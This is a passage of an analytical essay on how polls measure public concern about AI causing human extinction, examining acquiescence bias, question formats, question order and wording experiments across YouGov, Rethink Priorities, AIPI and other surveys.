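Acquiescence is also a poor explanation for the 11-point gap between Elsey and Moss's 59% and AIPI's 70%. If nobody in Elsey and Moss's poll agreed automatically and true support was the same in both polls, 27% of AIPI's sample would have had to agree automatically to produce 70% (0.27 + 0.73 × 0.59 ≈ 0.70). That is far more than the experiments found, so the gap must have other causes, such as AIPI interviewing only voters.

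### Support for a priority and belief in the danger

People can support making extinction risk a priority, or be concerned about it, without thinking extinction is likely. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports that, in an Australian survey from early 2024, about 80% of respondents agreed with a version of the CAIS statement, but only about a third thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. At least 47% must therefore have supported the priority without thinking extinction even moderately likely in that time. Acquiescence could account for only a few of those 47 points, because in the table, observed support of 80% corresponds to true support of at least 76%.

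*80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) keeps the idea of a priority in its headline, but the article describes the danger as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems", while the other account of the survey refers to extinction. Someone who read only this article couldn't tell that the question was about extinction.

In a US poll by Elsey and Moss, 59% of respondents agreed with the statement, while the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 15%. Elsey and Moss warned that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies. Someone might like the idea of a global priority but reject a tax to pay for it. They added that people may also support measures to reduce the risk from AI without accepting the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war.

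### Why some people disagreed

Someone who disagrees with a statement about extinction risk doesn't necessarily rule out extinction. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up survey in which 1,101 new respondents read the statement, said whether they agreed with it and explained why. The researchers sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one comment could count towards several.

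| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was to the ranking. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote, and many others said climate change was more urgent. Some of these people may still have thought AI was quite dangerous. Another respondent didn't see how AI could be close to taking over when Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message.

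Only 23.4% of those who disagreed wrote that AI wouldn't cause extinction, which is about 80 people, or 7% of everyone surveyed. Others may have believed this without writing it, especially those who thought humans would stay in control. Even so, a headline that described everyone who disagreed as dismissing the danger would be wrong about many of them.

The follow-up survey may also help explain why 18- to 24-year-olds were the most likely to disagree with the statement in the June poll. In the follow-up, 43.3% of the younger half of those who disagreed mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Young people may have rejected the statement partly because they cared more about climate change, and an item-specific question about the danger of AI might not show the same age gap.

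These percentages are rough. The researchers didn't weight the sample to match the US population, and they cautioned that people may not know the real reasons for their answers. They also analysed only the comments of people who disagreed. Those who agreed often just repeated that AI was risky, which is consistent with both sincere agreement and acquiescence.

### The CAIS statement before and after a talk

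*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* tests whether hearing arguments about AI risk changes how people respond to the statement. At the Harvard book talk in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares also wrote the study.

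Kestin and Soares gave an audience of about 180 people the same anonymous questions before and after the event and could match the answers of 89. In that group, agreement with the CAIS statement rose from 93% to 96% (about two more people), and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85% (about 11 more). The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment moved up one range, to 60–80%, and the mean rose by about 6 points to 56.9%.

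Acquiescence can't easily explain these changes, because someone who agrees with everything would have agreed both times. But people who have just listened to a speaker argue for a view may feel some pressure to say they share it, even anonymously. The study also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without hearing the talk.

The effect depended on how much people already knew. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the danger and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to show a pattern.

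Even in this audience, at least 36% agreed with the statement about priority before the talk but put the chance of disaster below 40%. Overall, 93% agreed, while only 57% put the chance at 40% or higher.

Kestin and Soares compared their result with AIPI's 70% and with a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, in which about 40% agreed. They suggested that the difference between their audience and the voters might partly reflect growing concern as AI advances. That is hard to judge because their audience was drawn by a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and may already have been more worried than the voters.

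### Agreement in other countries

In October 2023, Deltapoll asked adults in nine countries whether they agreed with a version of the CAIS statement, in a poll for a UK government body. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. In the summary, the statement appears without the words "from AI". If those words were also missing from the questionnaire, respondents may have been endorsing efforts to prevent extinction from any cause.

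At least 31% of people in each country took neither side. The United States was one of the nine countries, so American disagreement was at most half of the 26% that Elsey and Moss found four months earlier, and agreement was lower as well. The two polls may have differed in how easy it was to give a neutral answer. With so many people taking neither side, the share who agree is a poor guide to how divided a country is.

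Differences between countries are also hard to interpret, because some populations agree with statements more readily than others. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of attitudes across Europe, cites research that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of Germans and 15% of South Koreans always agree. If true support were the same in both countries, Germany's 40% would correspond to about 46% in South Korea. Acquiescence would then explain 6 of the 16 points between the two countries.

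A more recent UK poll, from April 2026, asked about AI in broader terms. It included two statements that are close to being opposites, which allows a rough check for acquiescence. According to King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), 41% agreed that AI has more disadvantages than advantages, and 39% disagreed that it is positive for humanity. Similarly, 24% agreed that it is positive for humanity, and 19% disagreed that it has more disadvantages than advantages. These differences of 2 and 5 points suggest little acquiescence, but the check is only approximate because a person could think that AI has more disadvantages for Britain and still consider it good for humanity.

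An Australian poll has used a true reversal. In October 2025, the polling company Roy Morgan asked half its respondents whether AI creates more problems than it solves and the other half whether it solves more than it creates. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) combines the two halves and reports that 65% took the negative view and 35% the positive one. People who always agree would have added to the negative view in one half and the positive view in the other, so they would mostly have cancelled out. But Roy Morgan didn't publish separate results for each half, so outsiders can't calculate how common acquiescence was.

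The Australian majority doesn't seem to depend on the agree/disagree format. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) offered two opposing statements instead, and 64% of Australians chose the statement that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, while 34% chose the opposite.

Roy Morgan asked whether people believed that AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and 25% said yes, up from 20% in 2023. It didn't ask a reversed version of the question. Yes/no questions can also encourage agreement, and the table shows that a figure this low is easily inflated. If 10% of people always say yes, the true share would be about 17%. The rise since 2023 is more reliable, because the same habit would have inflated both results.

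### Could acquiescence create a two-to-one majority?

People who cite the CAIS polls as evidence of public support have a good reply to the objection that acquiescence inflated the results. In Elsey and Moss's poll, people who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by more than two to one, a lead of 33 points. In the simple model, that lead would disappear only if 33% of respondents always agreed, which is more than double the highest average that Cruz and colleagues reported.

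The claim that most Americans support the statement is less certain. True support would fall to 50% if 18% of respondents agreed with any statement they were shown, not far above the 15% in the original experiment. If the share were 5%, as Cruz and colleagues found on their better panel, true support would be 57%. AIPI's 70% would remain a majority unless at least 40% of its voters always agreed.

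A supplied statement can affect answers not only through acquiescence but also by giving people a reason to agree. YouGov also tested statements about whether Britain should leave the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that many people know little about. When asked a neutral question, 20% of respondents were for leaving and 48% for staying. When YouGov instead asked whether people agreed that Britain should leave so that it could better control who enters the country, 38% agreed and 41% disagreed. The lead for staying fell from 28 points to 3.

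The wording of the CAIS statement could have a similar effect, because it assumes that AI poses an extinction risk and places that risk beside two dangers people already take seriously. If this wording raised the lead by 25 points, as YouGov's did for leaving the treaty, a neutral question would have found a lead of only 8 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because the CAIS statement doesn't include a separate argument in its favour, and the follow-up survey suggests that the comparison with nuclear war also put some people off.

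## Why does AI rank low when people choose among causes of extinction?

In the second week of April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. On 21 April, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the single most likely cause of human extinction, and only 4% picked AI. Public opinion can't have changed that much in ten days, but the questions were different. YouGov had people rate each danger separately, while Rethink Priorities had them choose one.

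Other polls, including YouGov (2023) in Britain and YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in the United States, have let people choose up to three causes from a list. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked Britons to write down three causes without giving them a list.

| Poll | Format | AI | Nuclear war or weapons | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Rate concern about nine causes | 46% | 66% | Fifth |
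| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Rate likelihood of nine causes | 44% | 70% | Seventh |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Pick one cause | 4% | 42% | Last of five |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Pick up to three | 17% | 55% | Fifth, level with bees dying out |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Pick up to three | 16% | 55% | Fifth of eleven |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Write down three | 9% | 42% | Seventh at best |

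The question format changes AI's percentage much more than its rank among other dangers. The percentage varies more than tenfold across these polls, but nuclear war, climate change and pandemics came ahead of AI in all of them, including the one in which people could express concern about as many causes as they liked.

### Rating each cause separately

In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 66% of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 66% about world war, 53% about a pandemic, 52% about climate change and 46% about AI. Fewer were concerned about an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) or an alien invasion (25%). These figures add up to 418%, so the average respondent was concerned about 4.2 of these nine causes.

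One in ten respondents was concerned about all nine causes. They add 10 points to the percentage for every cause, which makes the causes look more alike. Overall, 46% of respondents were concerned about AI, but among the other 90% the share was (46 − 10) ÷ 90, or 40%. By the same calculation, 62% of that group were concerned about nuclear weapons and 17% about aliens.

A quarter of the country expressed concern about an alien invasion, so some of the concern people express about AI probably reflects little real worry too. But concern about AI was 21 points higher than concern about aliens, so people were distinguishing between the dangers.

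The 46% supports the claim that concern about AI was common in 2023, but not that AI was a leading fear. AI's rank of fifth also depends partly on how YouGov divided the dangers. It asked about nuclear weapons and world war separately, and both ranked above AI. If it had combined them, AI would have ranked fourth even if everyone's opinions were the same.

AI ranked lower when people rated likelihood. Asteroids and an act of God moved ahead of it, and only infertility and aliens ranked below it. People apparently found AI more worrying than an asteroid but less likely to wipe out humanity.

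Concern about AI also came closer to concern about nuclear weapons among people who used AI tools more often. Among those who used them at least somewhat often, 63% were concerned about AI and 70% about nuclear weapons, a gap of 7 points. Among those who never used them, the figures were 37% and 69%, a gap of 32 points.

### How a choice makes causes compete

A rating lets people endorse every cause, but a single choice makes them leave AI out if nuclear war seems even slightly more likely.

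Suppose 100 people all think AI is "somewhat likely" to end humanity. Sixty of them think nuclear war is "very likely" to do so and climate change is unlikely to. The other 40 think climate change is very likely to and nuclear war is unlikely to. When pollsters ask all 100 to write down possible causes of extinction, only 20 think of AI.

| Format | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
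| Rate each cause (at least somewhat likely) | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Pick one | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Pick up to two | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Write down up to two | 60% | 40% | 20% |

AI comes first in the ratings and last when people pick one cause, although people's opinions are the same across the rows. In the discussion below Rethink Priorities' report, the researchers acknowledged that something like this could explain their 4% figure for AI. Many people might have had AI as their second choice, which a question allowing only one pick would not show.

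AI is unlikely to be a second or third choice for many people. In August 2025, YouGov's American respondents could pick three causes, and only 16% included AI. That is four times Rethink Priorities' figure, so AI is probably a second or third choice for some people, but the share choosing pandemics rose by more percentage points, from 8% to 26%. The lists differed and the polls were more than two years apart, so these increases are only a rough guide to people's lower choices.

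The limit on how many causes people could pick can't explain most of AI's low share on YouGov's list either. The percentages for all the causes, including "other", add up to 208%, and 10% of respondents didn't know. The remaining 90% therefore picked an average of 2.3 causes each, so at least a third of them left a choice unused and could have added AI without dropping another cause.

One way to compare the formats is to calculate AI's share of all the answers people gave. That share was 11% in YouGov's ratings (46 of 418 percentage points), 8% on the August 2025 list (16 of 208), and about 4% in Rethink Priorities' poll. AI's results then range from 4% to 11% instead of 4% to 46%, so most of the gap exists because some formats let people give more answers than others.

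### What 4% leaves out

In the same survey where 4% of Americans picked AI, 22% thought it was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. So at least 18% must have taken the danger that seriously and still picked another cause, or none.

YouGov found a similar gap in Britain in 2023, when 17% of respondents chose AI as one of the three likeliest causes of extinction but 64% thought the government should be developing realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. So at least 47% wanted plans for AI without choosing it as one of their top three. Support for AI plans was about as high as support for meteorite plans (62%), but far lower than support for plans for nuclear threats (88%).

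Choosing a cause doesn't show that someone expects extinction. A person who thinks humanity will almost certainly survive can still guess what would be most likely to end it. In the same British survey, 55% chose nuclear war, but only about one in ten thought a human extinction event was likely in their lifetime. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million would pick AI if everything else seemed even less likely, while someone who puts it at 30% would pick nuclear war if they could choose only one cause and thought nuclear war had a 35% chance.

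Reports on these polls sometimes mistake one of a respondent's choices for their top choice. In 2016, YouGov ran a headline saying that nearly four in ten people thought nuclear weapons were "the most likely cause of human extinction". Respondents could choose up to three causes, and the top four shares (38%, 31%, 27% and 26%) add up to 122%. Some of the 38% who chose nuclear war may have thought climate change was more likely. *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, Shawcroft's article for the London branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, describes a January 2025 result in the same way but mentions the three choices further down.

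### Why Republicans pick AI more often than Democrats

Making people choose among causes can also distort comparisons between groups. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI from YouGov's list. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats did. But when YouGov asked people in September 2026 how concerned they were about AI ending humanity, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives.

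Climate change is probably part of the reason. On the August 2025 list, 56% of Democrats chose it and only 12% of Republicans did, so Republicans had more choices left for other dangers. Excluding climate change, AI received 7% of Democrats' remaining choices (12 of 165 points) and 10% of Republicans' (18 of 185). This difference is smaller, and chance could account for what remains, since a gap of about 7 points is within the margin of error for groups of this size. Opinion also changed after 2025, and "liberal" and "Democrat" aren't the same thing.

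Rethink Priorities ran into the same problem in Britain. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to write down AI. The researchers had no obvious explanation, but suggested that Reform voters seldom mentioned climate change, which left room for a less common answer. They proposed asking people to rate each risk, which would show whether Reform voters consider AI more dangerous than other people do.

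Limiting how many causes people can pick is better than asking for ratings when comparing groups that may use the rating scale differently. In YouGov's 2023 ratings, adults under 30 were more concerned than older people about AI, but also about asteroids, aliens and several other dangers, so they may just have given higher ratings in general. That habit can't inflate the result when everyone can pick up to three causes. On the August 2025 list, 21% of adults under 30 picked AI, compared with 11% of people aged 65 and over, and both groups picked about the same number of causes. This makes it more likely that younger people see AI as a bigger threat, relative to other dangers, than older people do.

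### Bees, zombies and how to divide up the dangers

In August 2025, when YouGov asked Americans to choose from a list of eleven causes of extinction, 11% chose the bees dying out, 3% a zombie apocalypse and 2% an alien invasion. Together these answers received 16%, the same share as AI.

The three answers probably drew few people away from AI. If YouGov had removed them, and the people who chose them had switched to the remaining answers in proportion to how often each was chosen, AI would have gained 16 × 16/192, or 1.3 points. The true gain would probably have been smaller, because people worried about bees seem more likely to switch to climate change than to AI.

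Seeing zombies and aliens on the same list may make YouGov's option for AI, "Robots / artificial intelligence", look like another film plot. A split-ballot experiment could test this by leaving zombies and aliens off the list for half the sample.

The 3% result for zombies, which are impossible, suggests that a few people answer such questions carelessly or as a joke. Rethink Priorities' 4% for AI is barely higher. Its attention checks should have removed some careless respondents, but it would still be unwise to read much into a figure that small, or into a difference between 3% and 6%.

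The answers about aliens also show that far fewer people may pick a cause from a list than rate it as likely. In 2023, 25% of Americans rated an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 2% picked it from the 2025 list. AI's drop, from 44% to 16%, was proportionally much smaller. Compared with aliens, a larger share of the people who consider AI a likely cause must put it ahead of other dangers.

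How a pollster groups the dangers can affect the result more than an odd entry in the list. In January 2022, nuclear war led the British list with 43%, against 42% for climate change (YouGov, 2022). But when YouGov asked whether the cause would be environmental or technological, 51% chose environmental, which covered both climate change and asteroids. The technological group included nuclear weapons and AI. A writer could use the first question to argue that Britons feared nuclear war most, or the second to argue that they feared nature most.

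### Naming causes without a list

People who have never connected AI with extinction can still pick it from a list. If the question is open and they answer in their own words, only those who think of AI unprompted will name it.

Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". It used a language model to sort the answers into categories, and people then checked the results. After weighting, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroids, 10% natural disasters and 9% AI.

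In YouGov's British poll the year before, 17% had picked AI from a list. The open question should have produced higher figures overall, because almost everyone named three causes, while YouGov's respondents picked about two on average. Climate change did rise, from 38% to 58%, but AI fell by nearly half. AI's share of all answers fell from about 8% to 3%.

Rethink Priorities offered two possible explanations. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible once they see it. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, which a pollster's list would relieve. YouGov's results may also have differed because its question had no 100-year limit and its poll came soon after the CAIS statement had put AI and extinction in the headlines.

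With an open question, pollsters don't have to choose a list of causes, but they still have to sort the answers. Rethink Priorities put "war" and nuclear weapons in separate categories, which together came to 75%. It didn't count "technology" as AI, though some people who wrote that may have meant AI. The 9% is therefore closer to a minimum for the share who had AI in mind.

### Has AI moved up?

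YouGov has asked Britons to pick from the same list since 2016, when 5% chose AI. That share was 7% in February 2022 and 17% 15 months later, in 2023. No other cause rose over those 15 months. Support for contingency plans for AI also rose by 20 points from the year before, which suggests that AI didn't gain merely because other causes had become less frightening. But people were no more likely than before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime.

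News can quickly change which causes people choose. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the share of Britons choosing nuclear war rose from 43% to 61%, while YouGov found the shares for other causes effectively unchanged. Those shares could stay level because many people had not used all the choices they were allowed. If YouGov had allowed only one choice, nuclear war's 18-point gain would have had to come from other answers, and AI might have appeared to fall even if people feared it as much as before.

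The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on public awareness of extinction risk from AI, has repeatedly put an open question to people in the United States. It asks them to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", and counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% in 2026, after what the organisation called the "rogue AI summer". A comparable Dutch survey found 11%, according to Rethink Priorities.

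With about 300 people in each survey, chance could produce a difference of about 7 points between the last two. The 10-point rise is therefore probably real, at least among the kind of people who take these surveys. Participants came from Prolific, and the organisation doesn't mention weighting their answers to match the population. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk), Otto called the method rough and warned that some participants hadn't taken every question seriously. He considered the trend more meaningful than the 24% figure.

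"Aware" is also a misleading name for what the question measures. Someone who writes "robots" after watching *The Terminator* would count as aware, but someone who has read several books about AI risk and ranks it fourth would not.

In December 2025, 24% named AI, compared with the 16% who had picked it from YouGov's American list four months earlier. The list should have produced the higher figure, because people should find it easier to recognise a cause than to recall one. The December figure may be higher because people could give more answers. If nearly everyone named three causes, AI made up about 8% of the answers, the same share as on YouGov's list. The December wording was also weaker, since an event that "could potentially" cause extinction needn't be among the most likely to do so.

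These results make it likely that AI has gained ground on other dangers since 2025, but they don't show its new rank. The Existential Risk Observatory published only the share for AI, and YouGov's August 2025 list is too early to reflect the change. A share of 34% would have put AI just behind pandemics in Rethink Priorities' British survey. But Americans in late 2026 may have named war or pandemics more often than Britons did in 2024. If so, AI could have more than doubled its share since 2024 and still be well down the list.

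## Do earlier questions and introductory text change the answers?

People who have just read a warning from technology leaders might express more worry about extinction than people who haven't. Critics said this could have affected YouGov's first April 2023 poll, so YouGov changed the questions before the one on extinction. Concern stayed at 46%. This is reassuring, but the comparison wasn't randomised, and the randomised tests of related questions were too small or too insensitive to rule out moderate effects.

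### How YouGov answered its critics

The first poll had only three questions. It first asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence. YouGov (2023) then told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause in some AI development, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they supported the pause. The extinction question came last, after respondents had read only one side of the argument.

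YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April, using suggestions from journalists and social media users. The last column of the table shows which way each change might have moved concern about AI.

| Feature | First poll | Second poll | Plausible effect on concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question on AI overtaking human intelligence | Came earlier | Left out | Lower |
| Pause question mentioning "profound risks" | Came earlier | Came later | Lower |
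| Questions on extinction from any cause | None | Came first | Higher |
| Chance to call extinction from AI "impossible" | No | Yes | Lower |
| Question on how likely AI was to end humanity | None | Came before the concern question | Either |
| Other possible causes of extinction | None | Eight | Either |

In the second poll, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%. Another 10% said it was impossible for AI to end the human race, so YouGov didn't ask them how concerned they were. Skipping the question probably made little difference to the total, because few people worry about something they consider impossible. YouGov still counted these people when it calculated the percentages. If it had counted only the people it asked, the total would have been 51% (46 ÷ 90).

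The second poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, so the changes together probably moved concern by no more than 3 or 4 points in either direction. But each change could have had a larger effect if they offset each other. For example, if removing the "profound risks" question lowered concern by 8 points and opening with questions about the end of humanity raised it by 8, the result would again be 46%. YouGov could have separated the effects by randomly giving some respondents the old lead-in and others none.

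A third YouGov poll that month makes a large effect less likely. YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2023) asked about 16 technologies, including 3D printing and lab-grown meat, and then about when computers would become more intelligent than people. The 15% who said "never" skipped the next question, which asked how concerned people were about such computers "attacking humanity". Of the whole sample, 49% were very or somewhat concerned. An attack on humanity is a milder outcome than its end, so this figure isn't exactly comparable with the 46%. Still, three polls with very different lead-ins gave results within 3 points of each other.

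### Why AI worried more people than extinction did

In its second poll, YouGov first asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race, without mentioning a cause. 43% were concerned, 3 points fewer than were concerned about AI specifically causing it. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy.

In the best-known demonstration of this mistake about probability, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda. Most people they asked thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

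The poll's likelihood results for AI don't show this mistake. 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, fewer than the 51% who thought extinction from any cause was at least somewhat likely within a thousand years. AI scored higher only on concern, which doesn't have to follow the rules of probability.

The 3-point gap could also be due to chance, and it doesn't appear in the two age groups for which YouGov published both figures. Among adults under 30, 62% were concerned about extinction from any cause and 60% about extinction from AI. Among people aged 65 and over, the figures were 29% and 30%.

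Chance can't explain the larger pattern, though. YouGov listed nine possible causes of human extinction, and 83% of respondents were concerned about at least one. At least 40% of the sample must therefore have expressed concern about a specific cause after expressing no concern about extinction in general. Concern about nuclear weapons alone was 23 points higher than concern about extinction in general.

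A named cause is easier to picture. Question order may also have contributed, because respondents answered the general question before they had thought about any of the causes. If a random half of the sample had answered the general question last, concern in that half might well have been higher than 43%.

Some of the 46% may therefore come from naming AI as a cause. Changing the earlier questions could not remove that effect, because a poll about AI has to mention AI.

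### What the pause experiment could detect

In one part of its second poll, YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. The first version had no arguments, the second was the original wording, which mentioned the technology leaders' letter, and the third added the view of critics who said the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits". The table also includes two results from outside the experiment.

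| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Open letter only | 61% | 19% |
| Open letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |
| First YouGov poll, open letter only | 69% | 13% |
| Rethink Priorities, technology leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tested. The experiment was too small to support much more than that. If the three groups were about equal, each had 333 people. With support near 59%, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is

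1.96 × √(2 × 0.59 × 0.41 / 333) ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 points either way. The letter raised support by 4 points in the sample, so its true effect could be anything from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 11.5. The experiment rules out an effect of 20 points but not one of 8. To bring the margin down to 2 points, YouGov would have needed about 4,600 people per version, or some 14,000 in all. Its first poll had more than 20,000.

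All respondents, including those who saw the version with no arguments, had already answered questions about AI ending the human race, so they may have learned little from a mention of "profound risks". The letter might have had a larger effect at the start of a survey.

With the same wording, support for a pause after reading about the letter was 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second. That gap is larger than chance would normally produce, and larger than the differences between the three wordings within the second poll. YouGov pointed out that the first poll came soon after the letter's release. The question's new position is another possible reason, since some people may have found a pause in AI research less urgent after comparing AI with nuclear weapons and world war.

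Rethink Priorities found lower support, 51%, with a more neutral text later that month. Its text said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of giving the number, and attributed the opposing view to "other technology leaders". YouGov's balanced version was less even, because it cited more than 1,000 leaders on one side and unnamed critics on the other. The difference in wording could explain why support was 9 points lower, but the two polls also used different panels.

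The response options don't seem to explain the gap. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 24% were neutral or didn't know, compared with about 20% who took neither side in YouGov's balanced version. Among everyone else, 67% supported a pause in Rethink Priorities' poll and 75% did in YouGov's, so nearly the whole gap remains. More people supported a pause than opposed one under every wording, but the lead ranged from 26 to 56 points.

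### How pollsters describe AI

A poll's introduction can also change what people think the question is about. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll defined AI as the ability of machines to carry out "decision-making and thought processes similar to humans", and added that people sometimes describe this as computers "being able to think for themselves". The next question began "If computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence", as if AI didn't exist yet. In response, 9% expected AI to do more good than harm.

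Rethink Priorities found that result hard to reconcile with its own 48%. In April, YouGov's *Emerging Technology* poll asked people who had heard of AI a similar question about how it would affect society if it became widespread. The published wording does not describe the technology.

| Poll | More good (or "good") | More harm (or "bad") | Neither or unsure | Good, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
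| Monmouth, January 2023 | 9% | 41% | 49% | 18% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 53% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 48% | 31% | 21% | 61% |

Monmouth offered only three answers, and 46% chose "about equal amounts of harm and good". Rethink Priorities offered more gradations, and 19% expected an even balance. If the finer scale only moved people out of the middle, and all 27 points of the difference went to the positive side, Monmouth's positive share would rise from 9% to 36%. That is still 12 points below Rethink Priorities' 48%, so something else must have contributed.

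The description could plausibly have contributed to the gap, but the polls also differed in other ways, so the table can't show how much of the gap it caused.

In two experiments, changing how the technology was described made little difference. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that in 2018 researchers asked 2,000 Americans whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management, with the term chosen at random. About 82% agreed overall, and the differences between versions were too small to distinguish from chance. On a scale from −2 (total disagreement) to 2 (total agreement), the average was 1.49 for AI and 0.09 lower for robots, according to the Centre's *Appendix C*.

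However, the test had little chance of finding a difference. Only 6% disagreed with the statement, so a friendlier or more frightening term could have persuaded few more people to agree. The statement called for careful management, which is hard to oppose whatever the subject. When researchers repeated the question in early 2023, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues acknowledged in *Preliminary Survey Results* that it invites agreement.

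Another experiment in the 2018 survey shows that people attach different meanings to these terms. Researchers randomly gave respondents "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" and asked which of ten technologies used it. The term changed the answers for nine of the ten. Most people given "AI" thought that social robots and driverless cars used it, but most didn't think that Google Search or Netflix recommendations did. So in 2018 many people already associated the word "AI" with robots, even without a phrase about machines thinking for themselves.

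Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested human-like descriptions more directly. Between January and May 2026, they gave 718 people seven or eight pages to read about either chatbot technology or recommendation systems. The human-like versions said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain versions referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions that included whether they agreed that people might lose the ability to turn off advanced AI. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, they found evidence of little or no difference between the human-like and plain versions on nearly every measure, including loss of control.

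This weakens but doesn't refute the case that Monmouth's phrase made people more negative. Hou and colleagues changed the style of texts about existing products, while Monmouth's introduction may have changed what people thought they were being asked about, from a product they knew to a thinking machine that scientists had yet to build.

Earlier questions in Monmouth's poll could also have affected its extinction result. Before asking about a threat to the human race, interviewers asked whether AI drones should decide which buildings to attack and whether AI should monitor safety at nuclear power plants. Monmouth also asked both questions in 2015, so they are a better explanation for high worry in both years than for the rise between them.

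### The AI Policy Institute's wording tests

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Support for federal oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight "framings". These results can't isolate the effect of wording, because the proposals themselves differed. The 59% was for government testing for national security risks, and the 78% was for mandatory safety standards when the only alternative was no regulation.

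The survey's more useful comparisons keep a proposal almost constant and change the alternative:

- A temporary ban on building more powerful AI got 63% against no regulation, but only 21% against mandatory safeguards.
- A ban on new local data centres got 57% against data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38% against data centres with safeguards.

The first difference is 42 points, far larger than any in YouGov's pause experiment. A voter who likes safeguards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban when the alternative is no regulation and reject it when safeguards are offered, without being confused or easily led. A headline saying that 63% of voters want to ban more powerful AI would still be misleading, because most of them apparently want something milder.

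According to the report's methodology, the institute used "split-sample experiments" for several topics. But AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the published questionnaire and results, doesn't mark any question as going to half the sample. It gives the number of respondents for two questions that only some people answered, so the policy questions may have gone to everyone. If so, a voter's answer to one data-centre question could have influenced their answer to the next.

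The survey's question order may also have affected its finding that 56% of voters are more concerned than excited about AI. Thirteen questions about AI policy came first, and two of them mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Voters had also responded to a statement that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address it. They had to accept or reject the warning and the proposal together, and 84% agreed. The institute describes its question order as neutral, but testing whether the policy questions affected the result would require a version that asks the concern question first.

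None of the 35 questions was about extinction.

### The missing experiment on extinction

No pollster appears to have published a split-ballot experiment testing whether the wording or lead-in of a question about AI and human extinction changes the general public's answers. This is surprising, because the design is cheap and familiar, pollsters have used it on related subjects, and people have argued about the poll results for more than three years.

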